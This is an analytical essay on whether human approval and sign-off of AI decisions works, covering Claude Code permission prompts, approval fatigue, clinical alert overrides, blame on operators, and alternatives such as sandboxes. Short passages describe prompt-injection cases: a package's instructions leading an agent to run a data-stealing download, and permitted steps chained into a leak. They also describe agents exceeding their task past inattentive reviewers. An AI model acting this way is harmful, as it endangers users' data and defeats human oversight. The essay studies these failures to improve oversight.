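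The company's evidence from real work also favors the automated check, but it is weaker. The company looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. An AI model graded the sessions, and users had chosen which kind of approval to use, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

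The software developer Simon Willison, who has long warned about the security of coding agents, accepts the finding that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not make them safe. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post that shares its title with Anthropic's, Willison (2026) notes that the automated check still missed 11% of the commands. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claim to have stopped attackers from hijacking the agent. He gives the example of a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download some model files before running the tests. The download command looks like ordinary preparation but would steal the user's data. Willison doubts that any automated check could catch it, and a person who saw only the command would have no better chance.

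### Reading a 97% approval rate

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. On its own, this figure is weak evidence that they review carelessly. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. Anthropic says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans an agent presents for a whole task. This suggests that people read what they are asked to approve when they are able to judge it, though the figure doesn't measure alertness to danger, since many of those plans were presumably just not what the user wanted. A user can compare a plan with what she asked for, but a line of code may mean little to her. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that most approval prompts in current products show only the bare command, and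 that a prompt with no context at all leaves the user "essentially guessing".

Even a command that looks clear may not show everything it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a routine-looking prompt to run a set-up script, where approval allows whatever the script contains. Steps that are harmless on their own can also cause harm in sequence. For example, an agent with permission to read customer records and send email could leak the records by doing one after the other. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) concerns such cases, which a reviewer can easily miss because a conventional prompt leaves out the agent's earlier actions.

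Many users have stopped answering permission prompts. By June 2026, about half of those who ran Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, often one broad enough to cover almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* reports that the review step contributed to 105 of 290 reported incidents. In 80 of those 105, the user had approved everything in advance, typically to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 users read prompts carefully, and 13 chose "Always Allow" to make them go away.

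*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns developers not to treat repeated approval clicks as growing trust, because they may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. But some people check less for good reasons. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) adjusted their attention to the stakes, the time they had and their confidence in the system, though some noticed only later that they had stopped paying attention. Usage data cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) show that experienced Claude Code users rely less than beginners on what Baum and Laux call the gate, approving more actions automatically, but more on the switch, interrupting the agent more often.

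### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the ironies of automation, which Baum and Laux cite, described the underlying problem in industrial control rooms. Designers automate a plant because they consider people unreliable, but leave operators the tasks the designers could not automate, including monitoring the automation. Operators then get less practice, yet have to take over when conditions are at their worst. Reinbold (2025) writes in *Ironies of Agentic AI* that automation therefore makes a system depend more on a trained operator.

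Bainbridge also pointed out that if a computer can decide faster than a person and take more factors into account, the person cannot confirm in real time that every decision is correct. The person can only judge whether the results seem acceptable.

Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents. The user of an agent has to pursue her own goal while granting permissions, judging the accuracy of each step and foreseeing its consequences. To do that properly, she must track the agent's plan, the tools it is using and everything it has already done. People cope by taking shortcuts. Experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests.

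Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They also describe a possible feedback loop. If a developer trains its model on users' approvals, a tired reviewer who accepts anything fluent will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, and those summaries will make the next review shallower. This is plausible, but they don't measure it, and much of their evidence about agents comes from early studies and users' own accounts.

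A person's attention can lapse within an hour and recover after a break, while skill fades over months and a break does not restore it. Anthropic's experiment concerns only attention.

The closest evidence on skill comes from medicine. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a study of colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths that may become cancerous. After clinics introduced AI detection, doctors working without it found such growths in 22.4% of procedures, down from 28.4% before. The study was observational, so a different mix of patients or a change in effort could explain some of the drop.

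Gan and Gan also show how an organisation can lose checking skill through sensible budgeting. When an automated checker is very good, an extra hour of human practice prevents few errors, so paying for it looks wasteful. In their numerical example, which rests on assumptions about costs and learning rather than data from a real workplace, an organisation with a weaker checker detects 86.8% of errors while the checker works and 75% when it first breaks down. An organisation with a better checker detects 99.3% while it works but keeps up no routine practice, and detects only 21.5% when it first breaks down. A reviewer's record with working tools is therefore poor evidence of how well she could check without them.

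Some industries deal with this by requiring practice. In the United States, a nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to keep an active licence, and an airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. The EU's AI Act requires overseers to be competent but, as Gan and Gan point out, doesn't specify how they should stay competent once an AI system does the routine work.

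### Can better working conditions fix it?

Mitchell and colleagues propose many remedies, which they want organisations to combine. The table groups some of them by the problem they address.

| Problem | Proposed remedies |
|---|---|
| Attention fades during a session | Breaks, rotation between tasks, grouping related actions into one review |
| The reviewer adopts the agent's view | Record a judgement before seeing the agent's; answer questions such as what evidence would change it |
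| Skill fades over months | Regular work without AI, retraining |
| The reviewer has reasons to approve | Drop targets for output; choose reviewers who gain nothing from approval |
| Nobody knows whether review works | Plant known errors; watch for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same |

The planted error in the last row is the most useful place to start. It is the same technique as Anthropic's swapped command, and an employer could use it with staff working on their own projects, which would remove the experiment's main weakness. But Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, that employers could use the data to judge individual performance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure without reviewing any better. Users may also dislike systems designed to make them rely less on AI.

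One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that search engine users evaluate a page that has been returned, whereas an agent's users have to authorise actions in a plan already under way. That explains why adapting is harder, but doesn't show that people can't do it. The experienced users who approve actions automatically and interrupt more often may be adapting.

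The remedies also do little to make approving every step workable. Writing down an independent judgement before each of several hundred commands could take longer than doing the work by hand. Breaks and rotation slow the decline in attention, but even the fresh reviewers in Anthropic's study missed most of the dangerous commands. Most of these remedies make sense only if the reviewer has far fewer decisions to make.

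### Warnings that doctors dismiss

Hospitals have struggled with a similar problem for decades. When a doctor prescribes a drug, software checks for allergies and dangerous combinations and may display a warning. Here the computer checks the person, who has to judge whether the warning matters. The easy response is to dismiss the warning, whereas the user of a coding agent clears a prompt by approving it.

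*Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* reports that doctors overrode a median of 87% of warnings about drug interactions, with rates ranging from 49% to 96% across health systems. One large hospital's system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission, and a later review judged 92% of them clinically insignificant, leaving about four per admission that mattered. The hospital withdrew the system and redesigned it, which cut the number of alerts by 75%. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reports that some nursing staff in studies of wearable monitors disabled the alarms.

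Overriding an alert can be the right decision. In *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, doctors at one hospital dismissed 6,551 of 7,098 alerts, or 92%. For a third of these, they recorded that they would monitor the patient, for 27% that they would adjust the dose, and for 26% that the patient had already tolerated the combination. They gave no reason for 13%. If the recorded reasons were true, many doctors had taken the warning into account, but people can also choose a reason from a list without thinking.

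*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two ways alerts might lose their effect. One is overload, where a doctor has too much to do and cannot easily separate useful alerts from useless ones. The other is desensitisation, where she has seen the same alert too often. Cutting the total number of alerts should help with overload, but a doctor can still become desensitised to a single alert that keeps coming back.

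In some settings, people accept most warnings. *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists' Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems* examined 46,212 medication alerts in Saudi Arabia, and doctors accepted between 71% and 78%, with the highest rate in the emergency department. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, clinicians accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts based on the patient's own genetic test results. Emergency staff accepted 96%, while family and internal medicine staff accepted 48%. Neither acceptance rates nor override rates show how carefully clinicians read the alerts, but these results count against the idea that people inevitably ignore repeated warnings from a machine.

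### When checking takes the time that AI saved

Even an alert reviewer may find that checking isn't worth her time. In *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), the legal scholar Joshua Yuvaraj argues that the net benefit of AI to lawyers is often negligible because they must not mislead a court, so the more work they give to AI, the more output they have to verify by hand. In a newspaper commentary, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), Yuvaraj cites a study in which research tools made for law firms produced false information 17% to 33% of the time.

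Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) objects that Yuvaraj's argument lacks new evidence and that lawyers adopt AI for particular parts of a file, not for everything. Yuvaraj does present the paradox as a hypothesis. Testing it would require measuring the whole task, including the review.

Researchers have come closer to this in medicine, with AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies. In one randomised trial, doctors with access to drafts spent more time reading and no less time replying, and they sent longer messages. In another study, clinicians took the same amount of time but reported less exhaustion. NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that drafts saved about 20 seconds per reply, but that the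 effort of reviewing them may offset this.

Much of the burden comes from drafts that nobody needed. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 staff at a New York health system used only 19.4% of the AI-drafted replies to patients. The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that received no reply.

The length of a draft matters too. According to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), physicians say AI drafts save them about a quarter of their time on short messages, but correcting a long one can take more effort than writing from scratch. Tim Burdick, a family doctor who worked on the Dartmouth study, guesses that a draft helps substantially only if the physician has to edit less than 30% of it.

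Review time also limits how much time a better AI system can save. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, illustrates this with figures from GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks. An expert took 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review someone else's attempt. If an expert must review every output, the work can go at most about 3.7 times faster (404 divided by 109), even if the model is instant and never wrong. That would still be a large saving, so Yuvaraj's conclusion is too strong as a general rule. But it is far smaller than comparing the model's speed with the expert's would suggest.

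### What is one check worth?

Whether a particular check pays depends on four things. Let p be the chance of a harmful error, s the share of such errors the reviewer catches, H the harm avoided by catching one, and t the cost of the reviewer's time. Ignoring the correct outputs she wrongly rejects, the check pays if

p × s × H > t

The figures below are invented, except for the shares caught in the first two rows, which come from Anthropic's experiment. They assume 15 seconds of a programmer's time at $80 an hour, ten minutes of a benefits clerk's time at $30 and five minutes of a lawyer's time at $300.

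| Check | Chance of harmful error | Share caught | Harm avoided | Expected gain | Cost of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's command, early in a session | 1 in 10,000 | 17% | $20,000 | $0.34 | $0.33 |
| Same command after 50 prompts | 1 in 10,000 | 5% | $20,000 | $0.10 | $0.33 |
| Refusal of a benefit, with the full file | 1 in 20 | 60% | $1,500 | $45 | $5 |
| Citation in a court filing | 1 in 50 | 95% | $5,000 | $95 | $25 |

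The first check barely covers its cost, and the same check later in the day loses money. A reflexive click costs about two cents for a second of the programmer's time, which even a 5% chance of catching an error might justify if the click had no other effects. But it also interrupts her, holds up the agent until she responds, and uses up some of her attention, making her less likely to catch a dangerous command later. A prompt that would be worthwhile on its own can therefore be harmful as one of several hundred.

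Lijo uses a similar calculation to work out how long a reviewer should keep looking. Suppose she needs five minutes on average to find an error if there is one, repairing it takes ten minutes, and missing it means somebody loses 600 minutes later. Finding the error then saves 590 minutes, so checking is worthwhile only if more than 5 in 590 drafts, or about 0.85%, contain an error. Above that threshold, she should check for longer when errors are more common, for about 12 minutes if 10% of drafts are wrong but for less than a minute if 1% are.

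Whether the system is wrong 10% or 1% of the time, about 0.85% of drafts go out with an error, because the reviewer responds to a better system by checking less. Improving the system saves her time but does not improve the finished work until the error rate falls below the threshold at which she should stop checking. Making errors easier to find reduces the number that go out. These results assume, among other simplifications, that the reviewer knows the error rate and that her chance of finding an error follows a particular curve.

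Reviewers seldom know an AI system's error rate. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) describes a lawyer with no data on where her tool tends to fail, who must either verify everything or accept a serious risk. An organisation would have to check many drafts before it could justify stopping. Lijo calculates that it would need 352 checked drafts without a single error to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.85%. A wrong guess about the rate can let errors through. In a small experiment Lijo ran with AI systems as the reviewers, those told that the error rate was 3% when it was really 30% let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, while those told the true rate let none through.

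### Where checking everything works

The bottom rows of the table describe work in which each check is worth the effort. A legal filing contains a limited number of citations, and a lawyer can check in minutes whether a case exists. Missing an invented one can bring a court penalty and damage her reputation. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that such penalties keep lawyers checking even when it takes a lot of effort, and that the risk to patients keeps doctors checking too. Some lawyers still skip the check, and courts have reprimanded them for citing invented cases. It is much harder to judge whether an argument overstates what a real case decided, and a lawyer who has confirmed every citation may wrongly feel that she has checked the argument as well.

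Reviewers are also more useful when they have information the system lacks. In an example from the Dartmouth study, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote to her doctor about constant nausea. The AI draft suggested that the medication might call for a change in diet. The physician deleted this and asked whether she might be pregnant. The draft contained no obvious mistake, so a reviewer who only looked for errors could have approved it.

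*For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in medical notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. In simulations, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft note. Clinicians can check these notes well partly because they were in the room and can compare the note with what they heard. The benefits clerk, who sees a name and an outcome, has no such memory to check them against.

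Even clinicians have trouble noticing what a draft leaves out. A wrong dose appears on the page, but a doctor will notice a missing allergy only if she remembers that the patient mentioned one. She could write down the main points before opening the draft, but that would take some of the time the draft was supposed to save.

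## Is human sign-off an empty formality?

If the benefits clerk had an hour for every file, approval fatigue would no longer explain her mistakes, but her signature might still change nothing. She might see only the system's summary of the claim, or know that her manager will overrule any objection. Critics add that an empty signature also does harm, because it makes a bad system look safe and leaves the signer to take the blame.

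Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, writes that human review is quickly becoming the default safeguard for AI in American government. *Humanwashing* (2026) objects that a typical definition of "human in the loop", some human input at some level, is too vague to provide any assurance.

### How a signature can excuse a bad system

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other texts on how people should supervise algorithms in government. It uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular decision, so its criticism applies more to a clerk who signs off on individual decisions than to a supervisor who monitors overall figures.

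The policies take three approaches, and Green argues that none of them gives reliable protection. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, but an agency can get round this by adding a person with only a nominal role. Others tell officials to use their discretion, but officials often override algorithms wrongly. In several parts of the United States, for example, judges rejected recommendations to release defendants and so detained more people, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. The strictest policies demand "meaningful" human input, usually with explanations of the algorithm's output, but in experiments explanations have sometimes made people trust wrong recommendations more.

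If human reviewers don't reliably catch errors, requiring their sign-off removes the objection to a faulty system without fixing it. An agency that could not defend letting an inaccurate algorithm make decisions alone can defend using the same algorithm to aid a human. When something goes wrong, the agency and its supplier can blame that human.

Green illustrates the first half of this argument with a 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court. The ruling let judges consult COMPAS, a program that scores a defendant's risk of rearrest, provided that the score informed a sentence without determining it. The court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular, because the score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences and is pointless if it changes none. If the justices doubted its accuracy,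 Green argues, they should have barred it until someone improved it.

The second half concerns blame. Detroit police arrested a Black man because a facial recognition system falsely matched him. The three companies behind the system blamed the investigators, and so did the police chief, whose department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers should have investigated properly, but holds the chief and the suppliers more responsible because they chose to put such a system into use.

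These cases make the argument plausible, but the survey cannot show how often it holds. It records what policies require, not which systems agencies would have rejected without a human reviewer to reassure them. The evidence against reviewers also has exceptions. Green cites one from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many of a screening tool's errors.

Part of Green's argument applies even to reviewers who make no mistakes. By correcting every false match, they would make police facial recognition harder to oppose, even though many of its critics object to the surveillance itself. Green therefore wants agencies to justify an algorithm publicly before they use it, with evidence that any proposed human review works, and to win approval through a process that includes the public.

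### The operator as a crumple zone

The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) applies this image to people who are blamed when a system they had little power to control fails. Blaming them protects the technology's reputation.

At Three Mile Island in 1979, operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor because they thought there was too much water in the system. No instrument showed them the water level directly, so they had to infer it from a tank that stayed full throughout. Managers had also ignored recurring trouble with the filters that started the accident. Less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* announced on its front page that the accident was due primarily to human error.

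Rules can assign blame this way in advance. Elish explains that under American certification standards, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. People handle such sudden handovers badly, but if one fails, the autopilot has still met its standard, so officially only the pilot can have failed.

The death of a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 followed a similar pattern. An Uber test car was driving itself, with an employee behind the wheel to take over if necessary. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) gives the timing from the official investigation. The software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision but kept misclassifying her, and it first warned the employee 0.2 seconds before impact, which is roughly a human reaction time. Uber's software also disabled the car's built-in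 emergency braking. The employee had been looking down, allegedly at her phone, and she alone faced criminal liability.

She bore some of the blame, and so did the operators at Three Mile Island, as Elish accepts. A moral crumple zone requires only that a person's share of the blame be much larger than their share of the control. This makes the idea harder to apply than it seems, because someone has to estimate both shares.

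The nearest person doesn't always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses after technicians typed commands in a particular way. Newspapers blamed the computer. The technicians had no sign of a malfunction except their patients' pain, and investigators had already traced the fault to the software by the time the story broke. Elish expects crumple zones mainly where an accident is public at once and somebody was visibly at the controls. But news coverage can't be the whole explanation, because the participants who blamed the human more in Nyilasy and colleagues' experiments had read only a short story.

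### Reviewers who cannot see or cannot refuse

A reviewer can be a gate, in Baum and Laux's sense, without judging anything. Whether the reviewer exercises judgment depends largely on who framed the question. Jadad (2026), in *Leading Across the Spectrum of Human-AI Relationships*, warns that a decision may look human-led because a named person approves it, even though an AI system has already defined the problem and the options. If the clerk's screen reads "refuse: documents missing", she could spend an hour confirming that missing documents justify a refusal without learning that the documents are in the post room.

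In an experiment reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants agreed with an AI system's advice less often when they said they had used the underlying evidence (50% of those trials) than when they had not (64%). Participants chose when to use the evidence, so they may have done so when they already doubted the advice.

Other reviewers can see the problem but have no authority to act on it. Chiodo and colleagues discuss the 2019 fire at Notre-Dame in Paris, which involved an ordinary alarm, not an AI system. In French practice, alarms did not call the fire brigade automatically, so a person had to confirm each one. The message on the screen did not specify where the fire was. The employee on duty, working unsupervised on his third day, sent a guard to look, and the guard climbed to the attic of the wrong building. The employee then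 telephoned his manager instead of the fire brigade and could not reach him. More than half an hour passed before anybody called the brigade. The human check was meant to prevent false alarms, but the employee lacked the information to confirm a real one and, apparently, the confidence to act without permission.

### Monitoring, a final choice, or a conversation

Chiodo and colleagues classify human involvement using oracle machines, a concept from computability theory, which studies what programs can compute. An oracle machine is a program that can pause, send a question to an outside source (the "oracle"), in this case a person, and continue with the answer. A question is a "real query" only if different answers could lead to different outputs. The person may also answer with an emergency stop, which ends the run with no output and does not count as a different output.

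In the table, x is the case, f(q) is the person's answer to a question q, and g and the h's are calculations the machine does by itself.

| Type | Real queries | Output | Planning a car journey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None | g(x), or nothing if the person stops the run | The program offers one route, which the driver takes or ignores |
| Endpoint action | Exactly one, at the end | f(h(x)) | The program offers several routes and the driver picks one |
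| Involved interaction | More than one, with no limit fixed in advance | Depends on a chain of questions: q₁ = h₁(x), then q₂ = h₂(x, f(q₁)), and so on | The program asks when, why and with whom the driver is travelling, and may end by suggesting the train |

Mathematicians call the second arrangement a many-one reduction and the third a Turing reduction. A fixed list of questions does not amount to the third, because the machine could combine the list into one large question at the end. For example, twenty yes-or-no questions are equivalent to one choice among 2²⁰ (about a million) options. Chiodo and colleagues point out that this equivalence holds for an abstract oracle but not for a human, who can answer twenty questions but cannot read a million options.

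On this account, a clerk who can only confirm or block a letter is a trivial monitor. Baum and Laux call her a gate. Both descriptions fit, because no letter leaves without her confirmation but she cannot change what it says. If she could write a different decision, she would be taking an endpoint action. If the system asked her whether a couple had separated and chose its next question based on her answer, she would be in an involved interaction.

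The types also differ in what a person can fairly be held responsible for. A trivial monitor has no influence on the content of the output, so she is responsible at most for failing to stop it. An endpoint action makes it easy to connect the result with a person, even though that person may have seen only a score. Involved interaction gives the person the most influence and the best chance of noticing a problem early. But the person's answers change the machine's next questions, which in turn change how the person sees the case, so it may be impossible to establish afterwards whose contribution caused a failure. Chiodo and colleagues call this trade-off unavoidable. They want the law to require at least endpoint action, and preferably involved interaction, for high-stakes decisions.

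They also want courts to hesitate before holding the human solely liable under any of the three arrangements. They mention, as a possible model, British cases about workers who developed cancer after several employers had exposed them to asbestos. Nobody could tell which employer's fibres had caused the disease, so the judges divided liability in proportion to the time each claimant had spent with each employer. This rather weakens the claim that the trade-off is unavoidable, because a legislature could likewise divide responsibility among a developer, an employer and a reviewer without tracing the cause.

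The classification also describes only what a person's answers could do, not what the person does. A clerk with full power to rewrite every letter takes an endpoint action even if she has never rewritten one. Chiodo and colleagues recognise this limit. They treat the German credit-score case as an apparent endpoint action that had become trivial monitoring, because the lender considered little except the score. They also warn that a designer could ask a person a serious question and then ignore the answer. They observe that it is easy to prove that a human is in the loop but much harder to prove how much the human will be asked to do.

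### Overseers who overrule the machine and still discriminate

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human reviewers prevent discrimination. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people in Italy and Germany play applicants. As a stand-in for job performance, each person added up as many sets of four numbers as possible in five minutes. Each also received a loan of 100 units, which grew to 300, and chose how much to repay.

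The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI adviser. The "generic" kind took account of gender and nationality, which the "fair" kind ignored. The generic kind strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. In the banking version the generic adviser was 92% accurate and the fair one 85%, but the researchers had no separate test data, so both figures may be too high.

They then recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals, of whom 460 worked without AI, 474 with the fair adviser and 477 with the generic one. Each saw twelve pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to, and their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done. Those with an adviser saw its grade for every characteristic. The researchers also told them whether relying on the adviser might lead them to discriminate.

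| | Gender | Nationality |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
| Fair AI | No remaining bias | Bias not reduced |
| Generic AI | Favoured men | Favoured Germans |

Participants followed the discriminatory adviser as readily as the fair one, despite the warning. But they were far from rubber-stamping the advice. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely above chance. Most would have earned more by always following the adviser, whichever kind they had. They overruled both kinds partly to suit their own preferences, which influenced their choices about as much with AI as without it.

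These reviewers had real power and used it constantly, but they did not stop the discrimination. In interviews with 13 of them, participants put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of what was fair, and asked for guidance on when to overrule a recommendation. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human review alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

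The table uses people deciding alone as its baseline, and against that baseline the result is discouraging. An employer considering letting the generic system decide by itself would need a different comparison. Because participants followed the system's grades so loosely, they probably discriminated against women less than the system would have alone. The task was also artificial, since participants saw only six characteristics of each applicant and conducted no interviews.

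### Experts who adopt an AI system's judgement

An experiment with teachers gives a closer test of sign-off, because every reviewer had an error to correct. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed education experts the same student work with a mark that was deliberately too harsh or too lenient. Some were told that a person had given the mark, others that an AI system had. According to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, more than 1,300 teachers took part, and they were significantly less likely to correct an unfairly harsh mark if they believed it came from AI. The work and the error were identical, so neither a heavier workload nor a harder case can explain the difference. If Dolan (2026) is right about the teachers' attitudes in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, declared enthusiasm for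 AI can't explain it either.

Security analysts at a university were more independent. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) examines 108 alerts for which an AI system had drafted a report. The analysts kept some or all of the AI's text in 91% of their final reports, but they agreed with its verdict in only 67% and adopted its recommended action in 69%. They removed its recommendation in 24 of the 40 cases it had marked as uncertain and in 10 of the 30 it had marked as malicious. They had knowledge of their network that the system lacked, for example that students there often set up encrypted tunnels on their own devices. An auditor who measured only how much of the AI's text remained would have wrongly concluded that the analysts were simply approving its work.

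The converse error is also possible, because readers of a signed document often can't tell whose judgement it contains. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) reports that about 0.01% of published research papers disclosed the use of AI in early 2023, and that the share later rose only to 0.43%, although many journals have rules on disclosure. Professionals interviewed for *Learning from AVA* (2026), a study of an AI research assistant for development policy, disagreed about whether to mention its help, and some considered it an ordinary work tool that needs no acknowledgement. That may be reasonable for tidying prose, but a claimant has a stronger interest in knowing whether the person who signed a refusal made the decision or only accepted the AI's.

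### What a signature can still secure

Defenders of sign-off can accept much of this and still argue that catching errors was never its only purpose. *Better together*, an analysis of the EU's AI Act, links human oversight to accountability and empathy as well as to preventing bias. Elish also thinks it is reasonable to hold people accountable, since a machine cannot answer to society for what it does. A signature at least gives the public someone to hold accountable, but under Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition, the person who signed is the wrong one if they did not understand the system.

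A named reviewer also gives the affected person someone to argue with. Green replies that a review after the event comes too late to prevent the harm, even for people who know they can ask for one. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) adds that discussions of human review usually focus on the official using the system, and should also consider whether the person being judged can understand, question and reshape the decision. Sign-off helps that person do so only if the reviewer can explain and reopen the decision.

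The most practical reply is that refusals leave a record. A manager who saw that the university's analysts rejected most recommendations attached to uncertain findings would know where to improve the system. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, recommend letting reviewers justify their decisions to overrule the AI and monitoring the outcomes for emerging bias. But a reviewer who never refuses leaves no such record, and an organisation can find many errors by auditing a sample instead.

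Sometimes, too, a refusal is enough. The UK AI Security Institute's 2026 incident report describes a case in which a human reviewer stopped a harmful change. In Chiodo and colleagues' terms, a person who can only say no is a trivial monitor, but a reviewer faced with a harmful software change only needs to reject it, not write a better version. Refusal helps a benefits claimant less, because the claimant still has no decision after the clerk blocks a bad one.

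### Telling a real sign-off from an empty one

The obvious first measure is how often reviewers refuse to sign off. Some regulators, whose legal tests require more than a routine signature, treat near-constant agreement as a sign that the decision is really automated. Green objects that this rewards disagreement for its own sake. Two invented offices illustrate the objection. In each, an AI system gets 100 of 1,000 letters wrong before they are sent out.

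| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Letters the clerk refuses to sign | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong letters among those | 50 | 5 |
| Correct letters among those | 0 | 45 |
| Wrong letters that go out | 50 | 95 |

Both clerks refuse 5% of the letters, but the clerk in Office A has halved the number of errors, while the clerk in Office B has done no better than picking letters at random. Review adds information only if the clerk stops a larger share of the wrong letters than of the correct ones. A refusal rate of zero over thousands of decisions is still a bad sign if the system is known to make errors, but a higher rate proves little until somebody checks whether the refusals were right.

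An organisation can obtain the missing figure by planting errors among cases it knows to be correct. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports such a measurement. The researchers knew which of an agent's requests exceeded its task, so they could count mistaken approvals. Participants in the human-in-the-loop group approved 96 of 238 such requests, or about 40%. The Joint Research Centre's results suggest planting a subtler kind of error as well. A bank could give its reviewers two applications that differ only in the applicant's gender, on different days, and compare the decisions. This would reveal a bias that the reviewer shares with the system, which neither a refusal rate nor an obviously wrong letter would expose.

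An auditor should also ask what the reviewer knows that did not come from the system. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) tests an arrangement in which a person and an AI system judge each case separately. If they disagree, a second person breaks the tie, also without influence from the AI. Across ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, when the AI was correct, tie-breakers sided with it more often than did people who initially disagreed with it and were shown its advice. The arrangement takes a second reviewer's time whenever the first two disagree, which may be practical for medical scans but not for routine letters. A less time-consuming version is to let the clerk open the claimant's original documents before she sees the recommendation.

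Then somebody should follow a few refusals to see what happens to them. If the letter goes out anyway, or comes back to the clerk with a note telling her to sign, the button doesn't work as labelled.

The effort and risk involved in refusing may matter as much as whether the refusal works. Some American agencies require a written reason and a supervisor's approval whenever an official overrides an algorithm. The reasons are useful as a record, and Green lists the practice among those that deserve testing. But if agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes all that extra work, the procedure favours agreement whatever the evidence. An organisation could also ask for reasons in a random sample of approvals, and exclude refusals when it measures how fast people work. It could promise in writing that nobody will be punished for a refusal made in good faith, even if it proves mistaken. A clerk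 will believe that promise only after seeing a colleague keep her job despite wrongly holding up an important letter for a week.

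## What can replace approval of every step?

Instead of approving every step, people can set limits before the system starts, approve a whole plan, or decide only the cases that an automated check refers to them. They can also review reversible actions after the system takes them, or read a sample of the results. Most working arrangements combine several of these.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that Anthropic advises policymakers not to mandate particular forms of interaction, because manually approving every action adds friction without necessarily improving safety. The evidence on approval prompts supports this reasoning, but each substitute also fails in a different way.

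### Limits and plans

Limits that people set beforehand apply to every action, including those nobody sees, and they don't weaken as the day goes on. For example, a developer can confine a coding agent to a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps it away from the network and the rest of the computer. But somebody has to configure the sandbox for each new capability, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains, and giving the agent network access breaks the isolation. A limit can also be much looser than it looks. If Claude Code has permission to run any Python program, it can do almost anything the user can.

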